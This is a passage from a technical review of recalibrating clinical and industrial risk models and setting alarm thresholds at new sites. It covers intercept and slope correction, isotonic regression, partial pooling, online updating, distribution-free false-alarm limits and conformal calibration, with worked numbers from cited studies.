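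Adding the estimated intercept of 1.633 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 5.1, so a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 36% (odds of 5.1 to 9). The intercept's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.905 to 2.361, which gives a corrected risk between 22% and 54%. The interval is wide because only 82 of the 232 patients had a long stay, too few to estimate the intercept precisely.

This calculation leaves the slope at 1, but the estimated slope was 0.859, with an interval from 0.634 to 1.085. If Hu and colleagues estimated the intercept and slope together, both corrections apply and a predicted probability of 10% becomes 44%.

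The example also shows what a site gains from labels. Long stays made up 35% of cases at the second hospital and 21% at the first, so the base-rate correction would have multiplied the odds by only 2.1, turning 10% into 19%. That correction assumes a hospital with more long stays also has more patients who look likely to stay long. But the two groups were similar on every recorded characteristic except age, and the second group was slightly younger. Similar patients apparently stayed longer, which Hu and colleagues attribute to differences in care, discharge policy or referral. The median stay was 12 days at the second hospital and 11 at the first, and with a cut-off fixed at 12 days, a one-day difference can change many outcomes.

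Hu and colleagues chose not to recalibrate, arguing that a validation study should test the model as it is and that a correction from the second hospital might not suit a third. Those are good reasons for a validation study, but they don't help the second hospital if it wants to use the model. The researchers plan to collect 50 to 100 cases at each future site and adjust the intercept there. If uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, then with 100 cases like these, a predicted risk of 10% could be corrected to anywhere from 16% to 63%.

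### Predictions that are too extreme

A model that has learned chance patterns in its training data tends to give high risks that are too high and low risks that are too low. A constant can correct the average but not this spread. Logistic recalibration, which the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958, therefore estimates a slope as well:

log-odds(p′) = a + b × log-odds(p).

With an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. A slope above 1 spreads the predictions out. To estimate the slope well, a site needs events and non-events over a wide range of predictions. If nearly every case has a predicted risk of about 1%, the labels contain little information about the slope.

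Platt scaling uses the same formula but accepts any score in place of log-odds(p), so it can convert a score that isn't a probability, such as Epic's 0-to-100 score, into a probability. It assumes that the log-odds of the event rise linearly with the score. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), Platt scaling may need less data than isotonic regression when this assumption holds but can be biased when it doesn't.

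Temperature scaling sets a to 0 and b to 1/T. It always leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, so it corrects poorly for a change in the base rate. Some models have a built-in temperature, which can itself cause miscalibration. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested three networks that predict from a table of example patients. One of them, TabICLv2, has a default temperature of 0.9, which turns a risk of 3% into 2.1%. In simulations with a base rate of 10% and 3,000 example patients, its predictions met a strict standard of calibration in 8% to 13% of samples at the default temperature, and in 62% to 71% at a temperature of 1.0.

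None of these methods changes the AUROC at a site as long as b is positive, because an increasing map keeps the cases in the same order. A negative slope would reverse the order, so *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* excludes it from the valid recalibrations. Using different maps for different groups of patients can change the order between groups. Models with three or more possible outcomes are another exception, because each new probability can depend on several of the old ones. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, found that recalibration can change how well such models separate the outcomes.

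### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labeled cases by score and averages neighboring outcomes wherever they are out of order. Suppose six patients, from the lowest score to the highest, have the outcomes no, no, yes, no, yes, yes. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method averages them, and the new probabilities are 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

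These probabilities match the six outcomes perfectly, but two patients are not enough evidence for a risk of 0%. With thousands of labels, each step averages many cases, and the staircase can follow a distortion that no straight line would fit. The staircase also assigns the same probability to some cases that had different scores, which can change the AUROC slightly.

Good calibration on the fitting data is no evidence that isotonic regression has worked. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) reports that only three of six models corrected with isotonic regression passed a calibration test on new data, though all six came closer to passing than before. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), a study of models that predict cancer survival, Platt scaling improved the calibration of all three models it was applied to. Isotonic regression, fitted on about 360 cases,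 failed in four of five rounds of testing for each model.

### How many labels are enough

Ebrahim's study is the newest comparison of these methods. Its simulated patients have known risks, so, unusually, each prediction can be compared with the true risk instead of a yes-or-no outcome. It also includes real patients from populations with different base rates. The table gives the average error in percentage points before and after logistic recalibration.

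| Patients | Model | Local patients used | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no shift, 10% base rate | TabPFN-3.5, 500 development patients | 100 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Simulated, no shift, 3% base rate | Penalized logistic regression, 200 development patients | 500 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Stroke, base rate down from 80% to 55% | Four models | 500 | 20 to 22 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Sepsis, base rate up from 4.9% to 19% | Four models | 500 | 12 to 14 | 2.5 to 3.3 |

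In the first row, recalibration more than doubled the error. The model was already nearly right for its population, and 100 local patients, about ten of whom had the event, gave a noisier estimate than the original model did. Recalibrating on 500 local patients still made three of the four models worse, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, when the models had been developed on 3,000 patients from the same population. Isotonic regression was the worst method with both 100 and 500 patients.

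When the base rate had changed, the original error was so large that even a noisy correction was a great improvement. Correcting with 100 patients helped, though less than correcting with 500. The simulations therefore support leaving a model alone when its measured error is no larger than the likely error of the correction, but they don't show that a site should wait for 500 labels before correcting a large error. Even after successful corrections, a goodness-of-fit test still found miscalibration in 37% to 100% of the samples of real patients, depending on the outcome.

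Most published guidance states the required sample size in events instead of patients. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found a common rule of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each. The rule is meant to give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from good calibration, so it doesn't guarantee a precise correction. Newer methods calculate the sample size from the precision the site wants.

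When recalibration estimates only the intercept, the standard error is at least about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events, the 95% interval for the odds therefore extends by at least a factor of 1.2 in either direction. With 15 events, the number expected from 500 patients at a base rate of 3%, it extends by at least a factor of 1.7.

The aortic example had 82 events, but its interval still extended by a factor of 2.1 in either direction. This may be partly because the model ranked patients so well. When most predictions are close to 0% or 100%, few patients have outcomes uncertain enough to help estimate the intercept. Estimating the slope at the same time would also add uncertainty.

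When events are rare, even the rule of 100 requires a large sample. A hospital with Mass General Brigham's 2.9% sepsis rate would need about 3,400 encounters to observe 100 cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, so a random sample would need about 200,000 messages, and somebody would have to review each one.

### Choosing how much to change

When individual predictors matter more or less at the new site, adjusting the intercept and slope is not enough. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* gives an example from a model of couples' chances of having a baby through in vitro fertilization (IVF). Logistic recalibration multiplied every coefficient by about 0.74, so the coefficient for injecting a sperm directly into the egg, instead of using standard IVF, fell from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting the model, which is a form of adaptation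 rather than recalibration, estimated each coefficient separately. The coefficient for injection then fell to −0.006, so its apparent advantage disappeared.

The closed testing procedure is a way to choose among these options. It compares each simpler correction with a full refit, using a likelihood ratio test to measure whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would explain:

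1. Compare the original model with the refitted one. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the intercept correction with the refit. If the refit is not significantly better, correct the intercept only.
3. Otherwise, compare the intercept-and-slope correction with the refit. If the refit is not significantly better, correct the intercept and slope. If it is, use the refitted model.

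Each test uses the same significance level, usually 5%. If the original model is right for the site, an unnecessary update can happen only when the first test gives a false positive, so the order of the tests limits that risk to about 5%.

Van Calster and colleagues applied an extended version of the procedure to a model for women whose pregnancy does not show on ultrasound. The model estimates whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the uterus or is growing outside it. Its developers had data from only 197 women, 12 of whom had a pregnancy outside the uterus. With 1,422 later patients from the same hospital and 873 from another, recalibration greatly improved the model, but the procedure still selected a full refit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a full refit only when the sample is large for every outcome.

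With few labels, the procedure often keeps the original model because the first test cannot detect the error, so keeping the model is not evidence that it is well calibrated. Ebrahim found a similar problem in a rule that recalibrates after a failed calibration test and then tests again. When the second test found a remaining error, the recalibrated model was inadequate in 86% to 88% of cases, but when it found none, only about half of the recalibrated models were adequate.

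### Borrowing from the original model and from other sites

A site with few labels can use shrinkage to compromise between the original probabilities and a noisy correction. Shrinkage moves the estimated recalibration intercept and slope partway back toward 0 and 1, the values that leave the original model unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues used a related method for refitting, adding a penalty that grew as the coefficients moved away from their recalibrated values, and this improved calibration.

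Partial pooling takes the average of similar sites as the starting point instead. If m is the average intercept across sites, τ is the standard deviation of the true intercepts, and s is the standard error of one site's own estimate, then approximately

pooled intercept = m + w × (site's estimate − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²).

The more uncertain a site's own estimate, the closer the pooled estimate is to the average across sites. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* gives an average calibration intercept (m) of 0.24 and a standard deviation (τ) of 0.82 for 19 centers in CRASH, a trial in patients with head injuries. If another center's own estimate were 1.6, using it alone would change a 10% risk to 35%. With a standard error of 0.4, the pooled intercept would be 1.34 and the new risk 30%, while a standard error of 0.8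 would give an intercept of 0.94 and a risk of 22%.

*Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* reports the same pattern in estimates of the share of patients on a transplant list or with a transplant, which generally moved further toward the average for small centers than for large ones.

The method assumes that sites are, in the words of *Bayesian methods to determine performance differences and to quantify variability among centers*, "different but similar". A small site with a faulty device or an unusual population violates that assumption, so pooling removes part of a correction that the site needs. A site should therefore check for known differences in equipment, patients and definitions before joining a pool.

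Models fitted only to local data can be less well calibrated than models fitted to data pooled across sites. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* compares models for patients who receive a new heart valve through a catheter. Models fitted to a single hospital's data had an average calibration slope of 0.54, so their predictions were nearly twice as extreme as they should have been on the log-odds scale. A model fitted to data from all the hospitals had a slope of 0.89.

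### Updating as outcomes arrive

A correction can go out of date as patients and treatments change. One remedy is a sliding window, in which the site regularly recalibrates on its most recent cases and drops the oldest. A short window adapts quickly but contains few events, so the correction may reflect chance fluctuations rather than real changes.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) measured this trade-off in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, using a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built it on American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The table shows the results of updating the model every quarter with only the latest quarter's data. The Brier score is the average squared difference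 between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | 0 to 15 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

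Sixty deaths were enough to estimate one or two numbers but not 15. After quarterly refits, the predictions varied enormously with almost no relation to the real differences in risk. The closed testing procedure chose a full refit in five of the 24 quarters, which probably explains its poor slope. With updates every two quarters it never chose a refit, and its slope was 0.75. Refitting also recovered when the window covered eight quarters, with a Brier score of 0.113. (The AUROC changes slightly even under recalibration because it compares patients from different quarters, whose scores went through different maps.)

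The study probably overstates what frequent updating can achieve. Each update used the one-year survival of the previous quarter's patients, which nobody would have known when the next patients arrived. A transplant program would have had to use outcomes from patients treated at least a year earlier.

A site can also update its model only when the calibration error passes a set threshold. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients that used a moving window of 2,000 patients, advanced 500 at a time. The researchers updated the model only when its average calibration error exceeded 3 percentage points. Every updating method they tried reduced the error by about 10 percentage points, and correcting the intercept alone worked almost as well as correcting both the intercept and the slope.

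Bayesian online updating starts with a probability distribution for the intercept and slope, centered on the current correction, and revises it after each outcome, so it doesn't need a fixed window. A narrow starting distribution has the same effect as shrinkage, because the first few outcomes barely move the estimate. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) propose two versions in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. The simpler one, BLR, assumes that a single correction is right for the whole period. The other, MarBLR, allows the right correction to change at each step with a small probability, so it adapts faster but is more sensitive to noise.

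They measure the two possible mistakes separately. Type I regret is how much worse the updated model does on average than the original would have done, and it grows when a site updates too eagerly. Type II regret is how much worse it does than the best sequence of corrections chosen in hindsight, and it grows when a site updates too slowly. For BLR, the upper limit on Type I regret shrinks roughly in proportion to

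(d ÷ T) × log(1 + T ÷ d),

where d is the number of parameters and T is the number of outcomes so far. The limit holds however the data change, but it is looser for corrections with more parameters. MarBLR's limit has an additional term that does not shrink toward zero, which is the price of always being ready for another change.

Feng and colleagues tested both versions on 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Diagnoses became less common over the period, and the original model's calibration deteriorated. The original model's average error was 1.53 on an index where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.69 under BLR and 0.45 under MarBLR. The researchers consider BLR sufficient in most settings, but the more flexible MarBLR clearly performed better here.

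Their guarantee covers only the average over time and all patients. In the simulations, calibration briefly got worse at the start, when few outcomes were available. A single correction for everyone left an error of 0.59 in a subgroup that made up 20% of patients, compared with 0.18 in the rest. Allowing separate corrections reduced the smaller group's error to 0.50 and raised the larger group's to 0.23. The method also needs accurate outcomes, which are harder to obtain once alarms start to change how staff treat patients.

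Some monitoring designs already include automatic recalibration, but there is little evidence of how well it works at new sites. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a monitor for cardiac intensive care that combines Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and recalibrates for a site when its calibration drifts. Its expected calibration error was 0.001 on 5,049 patients the model had not seen. But those patients came from the same database as the training data, so the result doesn't show how well automatic recalibration would work at another hospital.

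## Setting the alarm threshold for each site

A site can choose its alarm threshold by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, by setting a target false-alarm rate, or by setting a target sensitivity. These rules can give different thresholds for the same monitor, and they need different kinds and amounts of local data.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. Of 100 cases with a 5% risk, about 5 are events. Raising an alarm for all 100 causes 95 false alarms, or 95 units of harm. Raising none causes 5 misses, which also come to 5 × 19 = 95 units. The two choices are equally bad at 5%, so that is the threshold. In general,

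threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The formula can also be used to infer the relative harms from a threshold. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* uses it to show that a doctor who treats at a 5% risk implicitly regards an untreated disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. A 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, so for him a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

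The cost ratio gives the odds at the threshold, which are easy to confuse with the probability. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a miss is five times as costly as a false alarm and the threshold is set at 1/5, but the formula gives a probability of 1/6. The example is right that a calibrated model needs no threshold tuning once the costs are known.

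The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tests a model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical care patients. Nearly 70% of the patients the model classified as high risk at an external site survived. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm brings an extra visit from a doctor, but not if it leads doctors to withdraw life support. The researchers call their threshold descriptive and warn against using it to limit treatment.

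*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* points out that choosing a round number as the threshold can do avoidable harm. If weighing the harm of missed events against that of false alarms gives a threshold of 5% but a hospital uses 10%, patients with risks between 5% and 10% get no alarm, even though the expected benefit of an alarm would outweigh its harm.

### When sites can share a threshold

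The cost formula does not include the base rate, so two hospitals with the same costs and calibrated probabilities can both use a 5% threshold, even if sepsis is ten times more common at one of them. The probabilities already reflect that difference. They have to be accurate near the threshold, however. If patients with a predicted risk of 4% have an actual risk of 8%, they will wrongly get no alarm, even if the predictions are right on average.

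The hospitals will still receive different numbers of alarms. If one receives more than its staff can answer, each further false alarm delays the response to a real one. False alarms then do more harm at that hospital than elsewhere, so it needs a higher threshold.

A cut-off on an uncalibrated score depends on the base rate. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) show that the rule with the lowest expected cost depends on a single ratio, the base rate times the cost of a miss, divided by the product of the share of non-event cases and the cost of a false alarm. The table applies this to an imaginary monitor at two sites that differ only in base rate. Each false alarm costs 1 and each miss costs 19, and the table gives costs per 10,000 cases.

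| Cut-off on the raw score | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Cost at a 10% base rate | Cost at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 1% | 6,740 | 764 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 4,250 | 875 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 2,750 | 2,075 |

The low cut-off is the cheapest at the first site and the most expensive at the second. Fixing either the false-alarm rate at 5% or the sensitivity at 80% would select the middle cut-off at both sites, although it is not the cheapest at either.

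Real sites also score similar patients differently, which is one reason a raw score may need a local cut-off even when every site uses the same target sensitivity. For example, the local cut-offs for Epic's tuned sepsis model ranged from 14 to 37. A site can instead recalibrate the score to a probability and use the shared threshold, but this also requires local labels.

### Local cut-offs for grading eye disease

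Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *CalibCause*, measured how much of the performance a model loses at a new site can be recovered with local cut-offs. Their models use photographs of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. They trained the models on images from Chinese hospitals and an Indian screening program, and tested them on EyePACS, a set of images from another screening program.

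The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human graders and 0 for chance agreement. An error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one, so choosing cut-offs to maximize kappa is a way of setting thresholds according to how serious each error is. The researchers averaged each model's predicted grades, weighted by their probabilities, and fitted four cut-offs to divide this average into five grades. They fitted the cut-offs on 200 labeled EyePACS images and repeated the fitting with 30 random samples.

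| Model | Kappa before | Kappa with local cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.524 | 0.597 |
| Version trained without image-quality labels | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| Plain image network | 0.547 | 0.565 |

The full model reached a kappa of 0.746 when its training data included EyePACS images. Local cut-offs therefore recovered about a third of the kappa it lost without those images. Fitting new cut-offs for the model trained on EyePACS images raised kappa by only 0.011, so most of the gain at the new site came from correcting a shift in the boundaries between grades.

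Leaving out EyePACS also removed about two-thirds of the training images, so part of the remaining gap may come from having less training data rather than from the change of site. The plain network's gain was smaller than the standard deviation across its 30 samples (0.023), and Sulman and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. They expect programs that adopt a model from elsewhere to reset the grade boundaries with a few hundred local images. But if the boundaries moved because local graders apply the scale differently, the new boundaries will reproduce those graders' habits, and a program should check that it wants this.

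### How many normal cases a false-alarm limit requires

A site that cannot agree on costs may prefer to limit its false-alarm rate. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which is to detect as many events as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. The criterion treats the base rate as unknown. To set such a threshold for an existing score, a site needs only cases without the event, and most sites have plenty of them.

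Suppose a site takes m normal cases, sets the threshold at the highest of their scores, and raises an alarm only for scores above it. The false-alarm limit is 1%. If at least one of the m cases belongs to the highest-scoring 1% of all normal cases, the threshold is high enough. It can be too low only if all m cases come from the other 99%, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power m. For a general limit α and an accepted chance of failure δ, the site needs

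(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ log(δ) ÷ log(1 − α).

With α = 1% and δ = 5%, m is 299 normal cases. At the same δ, m falls to 59 for α = 5% and to 29 for α = 10%. The method is distribution-free, so these numbers hold whatever the shape of the score distribution. However, the cases must come from the same population as future cases and be independent, so 300 photographs of the same ten parts would not be enough.

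Setting the threshold at the highest score makes the monitor miss events that the limit would have allowed it to catch. With 299 normal cases, the average false-alarm rate under this rule is 1 in 300, about a third of the limit. A site with more normal cases can set the threshold at a lower-ranked score and keep the same guarantee.

Labeling mistakes also affect the threshold, because event cases mislabeled as normal usually have high scores and push it up. The false-alarm limit still holds, but if the threshold is set at the highest score among the normal cases, a single mislabeled event can ruin the monitor's sensitivity.

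### False alarms in factory inspection

In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) tested this method on monitors that look for manufacturing defects. The main experiment used three detectors, three kinds of optical image and three random splits of the data. Deng set each threshold using 150 normal images, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. This put the threshold at the 142nd-lowest of the 150 scores. Deng then measured the false-alarm rate on 200 other normal images.

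The average rate for each combination of detector and image type was between 4.8% and 6.8%. This is expected, because a threshold at the 142nd of 150 scores gives an average rate of 9 in 151, or 6%. The difference between 6% and 10% is the safety margin for an unlucky sample.

Even with false alarms controlled, the detectors missed many small defects, catching between 9% and 71% of them. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.974, caught between 45.5% and 87.9% depending on the split, although its AUROC varied by only about 0.006. The set had only 33 small defects, and the threshold depended on a handful of high-scoring normal images, which could both have contributed to the variation.

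In a second data set, of magnetic tiles, five of the six thresholds gave false-alarm rates between 4.8% and 9.2%. The sixth gave 12.3% on 786 normal images, above the limit. About 3% of thresholds set this way should give a rate above the limit, so one failure among the 33 that Deng set in the two main experiments is unsurprising. A factory with such a threshold cannot tell from its calibration images that its false-alarm rate is above the limit.

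Deng recommends considering a new threshold after a change of camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. Deng used two public data sets rather than streams from several factories, so the study supports setting thresholds locally but did not test how an old threshold performs after a move.

### Why the miss rate takes longer to verify

The same formula applies to misses. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent events, the site can be 95% confident that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 90%, because a monitor with lower sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. If the monitor misses one event, the site needs 46 events for the same confidence. The table assumes no errors and a base rate of 2%.

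| Largest error rate, with 95% confidence | Cases of the relevant kind | Total cases to verify the false-alarm rate | Total cases to verify the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 305 | 14,950 |

A site can therefore verify its false-alarm rate long before it can verify its miss rate. After 305 cases it can support a 1% false-alarm limit, but it will have seen only about six events. Even if the model catches all six, its sensitivity could be only just over 60%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a site would need about 58,000 messages to see 29 events.

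A site that has only normal cases can easily set a threshold that keeps false alarms low enough for staff not to complain, but it can't easily tell whether the monitor still raises alarms for real events. The site can find events faster by reviewing the cases with the highest scores, but it will then overestimate sensitivity because it is least likely to review the events that the monitor scored low.

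### Silencing false alarms in intensive care

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, directly limit the dangerous error of silencing a real alarm. They study bedside monitor alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. In their data set of 5,037 alarms from three American hospitals, experts had judged 71% to be false. They trained a network to estimate the probability that an alarm is real. Their system silences alarms with a low probability, keeps those with a high one, and refers the rest for review.

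The main constraint is a cap, such as 5%, on the share of silenced alarms that were real. For each candidate threshold, the researchers counted the real alarms it would silence and calculated an upper confidence bound on their share of all silenced alarms. Among the thresholds whose bound was at or below the cap, they chose the one that silenced the most false alarms.

Trying many thresholds increases the chance that one passes by luck, so the researchers divided the 5% chance of failure by the number of candidates. By the formula above, a single threshold fixed in advance needs at least 59 silenced alarms, none of them real, to meet a 5% limit. The minimum rises to 138 with 59 candidates and to 191 with 885. The larger set combined the probability threshold with a second threshold on signal quality, but adding it did not improve the results.

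On the benchmark's standard test set of 482 alarms, the version with 59 candidates met the 5% limit in all three training runs. On average, it silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the real ones. In the worst run, it silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 real ones.

The correction for multiple candidates was worthwhile. In a second experiment, with 15 runs on other splits of the data, choosing the largest threshold that met the 5% limit on the calibration alarms without the correction broke the limit on new alarms in 10 runs. With the correction, 14 runs produced an acceptable threshold, and none of these thresholds broke the limit on new alarms.

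Syed and Yasaei also projected how many labeled alarms a hospital would need before every run could meet each limit.

| Limit on real alarms among those silenced | Standard test, 59 candidates | Standard test, 885 candidates | Second experiment, 59 candidates | Second experiment, 885 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| 5% | 500 | 800 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 3,000 | Over 8,000 | Over 8,000 |
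| 1% | Over 8,000 | Over 8,000 | Never | Over 8,000 |

The model ranked alarms better in the standard test (AUROC 0.953 against 0.926), which probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. "Never" means that even the safest useful threshold silenced too many real alarms, so more labels would not help.

The choice of limit also needs care, because it caps the percentage of silenced alarms that are real, which can differ from the percentage of real alarms that are silenced. In the second experiment, with 885 candidates, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the real alarms silenced from 105 to 690 of 4,323 (2.4% to 16%). The separate threshold for keeping alarms is a fixed-sensitivity rule, set to retain at least 95% of real alarms in the selection data, and it has no guarantee.

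The main limit also does not hold for every group of patients. About 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse signal. Among these, 7.5% of silenced alarms were real (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% when all signals were present. The data set does not identify hospitals, so the researchers could not check whether the limit held at each of the three hospitals.

### Conformal calibration and its average guarantee

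Conformal calibration also sets a threshold by ranking labeled cases, but its usual guarantee is an average over calibration samples and future cases. For a model that predicts death, it works as follows:

1. Take n labeled patients and give each an error score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to what actually happened.
2. For 90% coverage, find the error score with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold.
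3. For a new patient, list every outcome whose error score would be no higher than the threshold. The list can contain death, survival, both or neither.

If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, the new patient's error score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores. The list therefore contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. The same argument applied only to normal cases gives an average false-alarm rate of at most 1% with 99 cases. Deng's method needs 299 cases because it guarantees that 95% of calibration samples will give a threshold that meets this limit.

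Cases from a new hospital are usually not exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) gives the example of brain-imaging centers with different scanners, settings and patients. One remedy it describes is importance weighting of the calibration cases, which corrects only for covariate shift.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, show how a correct average can hide errors at every hospital. In their constructed example, a method sets separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement. It has these coverage rates:

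| | First group of patients | Second group of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% | 100% |
| Hospital B | 100% | 80% |
| Both hospitals together | 90% | 90% |

They then tested the method on 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals, using different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. In the pooled results, separate thresholds brought coverage in the worse-covered group closer to 90% than a single threshold did, by 1.9 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.2 for a neural network and 0.3 for boosted trees. When the researchers evaluated each hospital separately, the gain fell to 0.5 points for logistic regression and almost to zero for the neural network. For boosted trees, it became a loss of 0.2 points, though neither the pooled gain nor this loss was statistically significant.

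Separating the patients by outcome revealed a more serious failure for an alarm. With boosted trees and the separate thresholds, coverage was 89.5% overall, but for patients who died, the list of possible outcomes included death only 16.1% of the time. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the method could reach nearly 90% coverage by being right about survivors. Calibrating by both risk and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but the list then contained both outcomes for 63.7% of patients, which gives a doctor little to act on.

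Shahid (2026), in *When Average Calibration Fails*, found larger failures at individual hospitals. A network outlined brain tumors on scans of 1,251 patients, and a conformal threshold was supposed to keep the share of each tumor that the network missed below 10% on average. With one threshold for all hospitals, the missed share exceeded this limit at an average of 8 of the 20 hospitals and reached 17.8% at the worst one. Some hospitals had only a few test patients and may have exceeded the limit by chance, but the missed share was 15.0% at one hospital with 382 patients in the data set.

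Setting a separate threshold for each hospital reduced the number of failing hospitals to 1.3 on average, but made the outlined regions 83 times as large as the tumors. The method adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1) to the measured miss rate, where n is the number of calibration patients. With five patients the margin alone is 17%, so a small hospital can meet a 10% limit only by marking nearly the whole scan as tumor.

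Partial pooling gave a usable compromise, with 2.7 failing hospitals and regions twice the size of the tumors. An unweighted average of the hospitals' own thresholds did about as well, with 1.7 failing hospitals and regions 2.3 times the size of the tumors. It worked largely because the small hospitals' extremely cautious thresholds made the average more cautious, so it might do worse in a network with fewer small hospitals.

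## Adapting or retraining the model for a site

A new threshold or probability map cannot fix a monitor that ranks a site's event cases below its non-event cases. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report such a failure in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*. They trained four models on BRACS, a public collection of scanned breast tissue slides, and applied them to slides from a hospital in Granada, Spain. One task was to separate usual ductal hyperplasia, a harmless overgrowth of cells, from atypical ductal hyperplasia, which often leads to surgery. The models' AUROCs for this task were between 0.21 and 0.41, so the harmless slides usually got the higher scores. The test used only 19 slides, but none of the four models came close to a useful ranking.

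A site in this position has to change the model or its inputs. The methods differ most in the data they need.

| Method | What changes | Needs the original training data | Needs local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | How much each training case counts | Yes | No |
| CORAL | Training features, then the classifier | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | The network that computes features | Yes | No |
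| Local normalization | The scaling of inputs or features | No | No |
| Entropy minimization | A few internal parameters | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters | No | Yes |

A hospital that buys a model rarely gets the training data, so in practice only the vendor can use the first three methods. Some local labels are still needed to check whether a method worked, even if the method itself doesn't use them.

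### Importance weighting

Importance weighting retrains the model so that training cases resembling the site's cases count for more. A training case with input x gets the weight

w(x) = p_site(x) ÷ p_train(x),

which is how much more common that input is at the site. The usual steps are:

1. Mix equal numbers of inputs from the training data and the site, and train a classifier to predict where each came from.
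2. Use its odds as weights. A training case with a 75% predicted chance of coming from the site gets a weight of 3.
3. Retrain the monitor, multiplying its error on each training case by that case's weight.

In the earlier example of an older population, three-quarters of the training patients with a fast pulse were under 65, compared with a quarter at the new hospital. The younger patients therefore get a weight of 1/3 and the older ones a weight of 3. A model that takes only the pulse as input then learns a risk of 60%, the correct figure for the new hospital, instead of 40%. A model that also takes age as input gains nothing, because its risks were already correct.

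Reweighting fails where the training data have no cases similar to those at the site. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that every input that occurs at the site must have at least some minimum density in the training data. For example, if the training hospital treated no children, the training data contain no children's records to weight more heavily.

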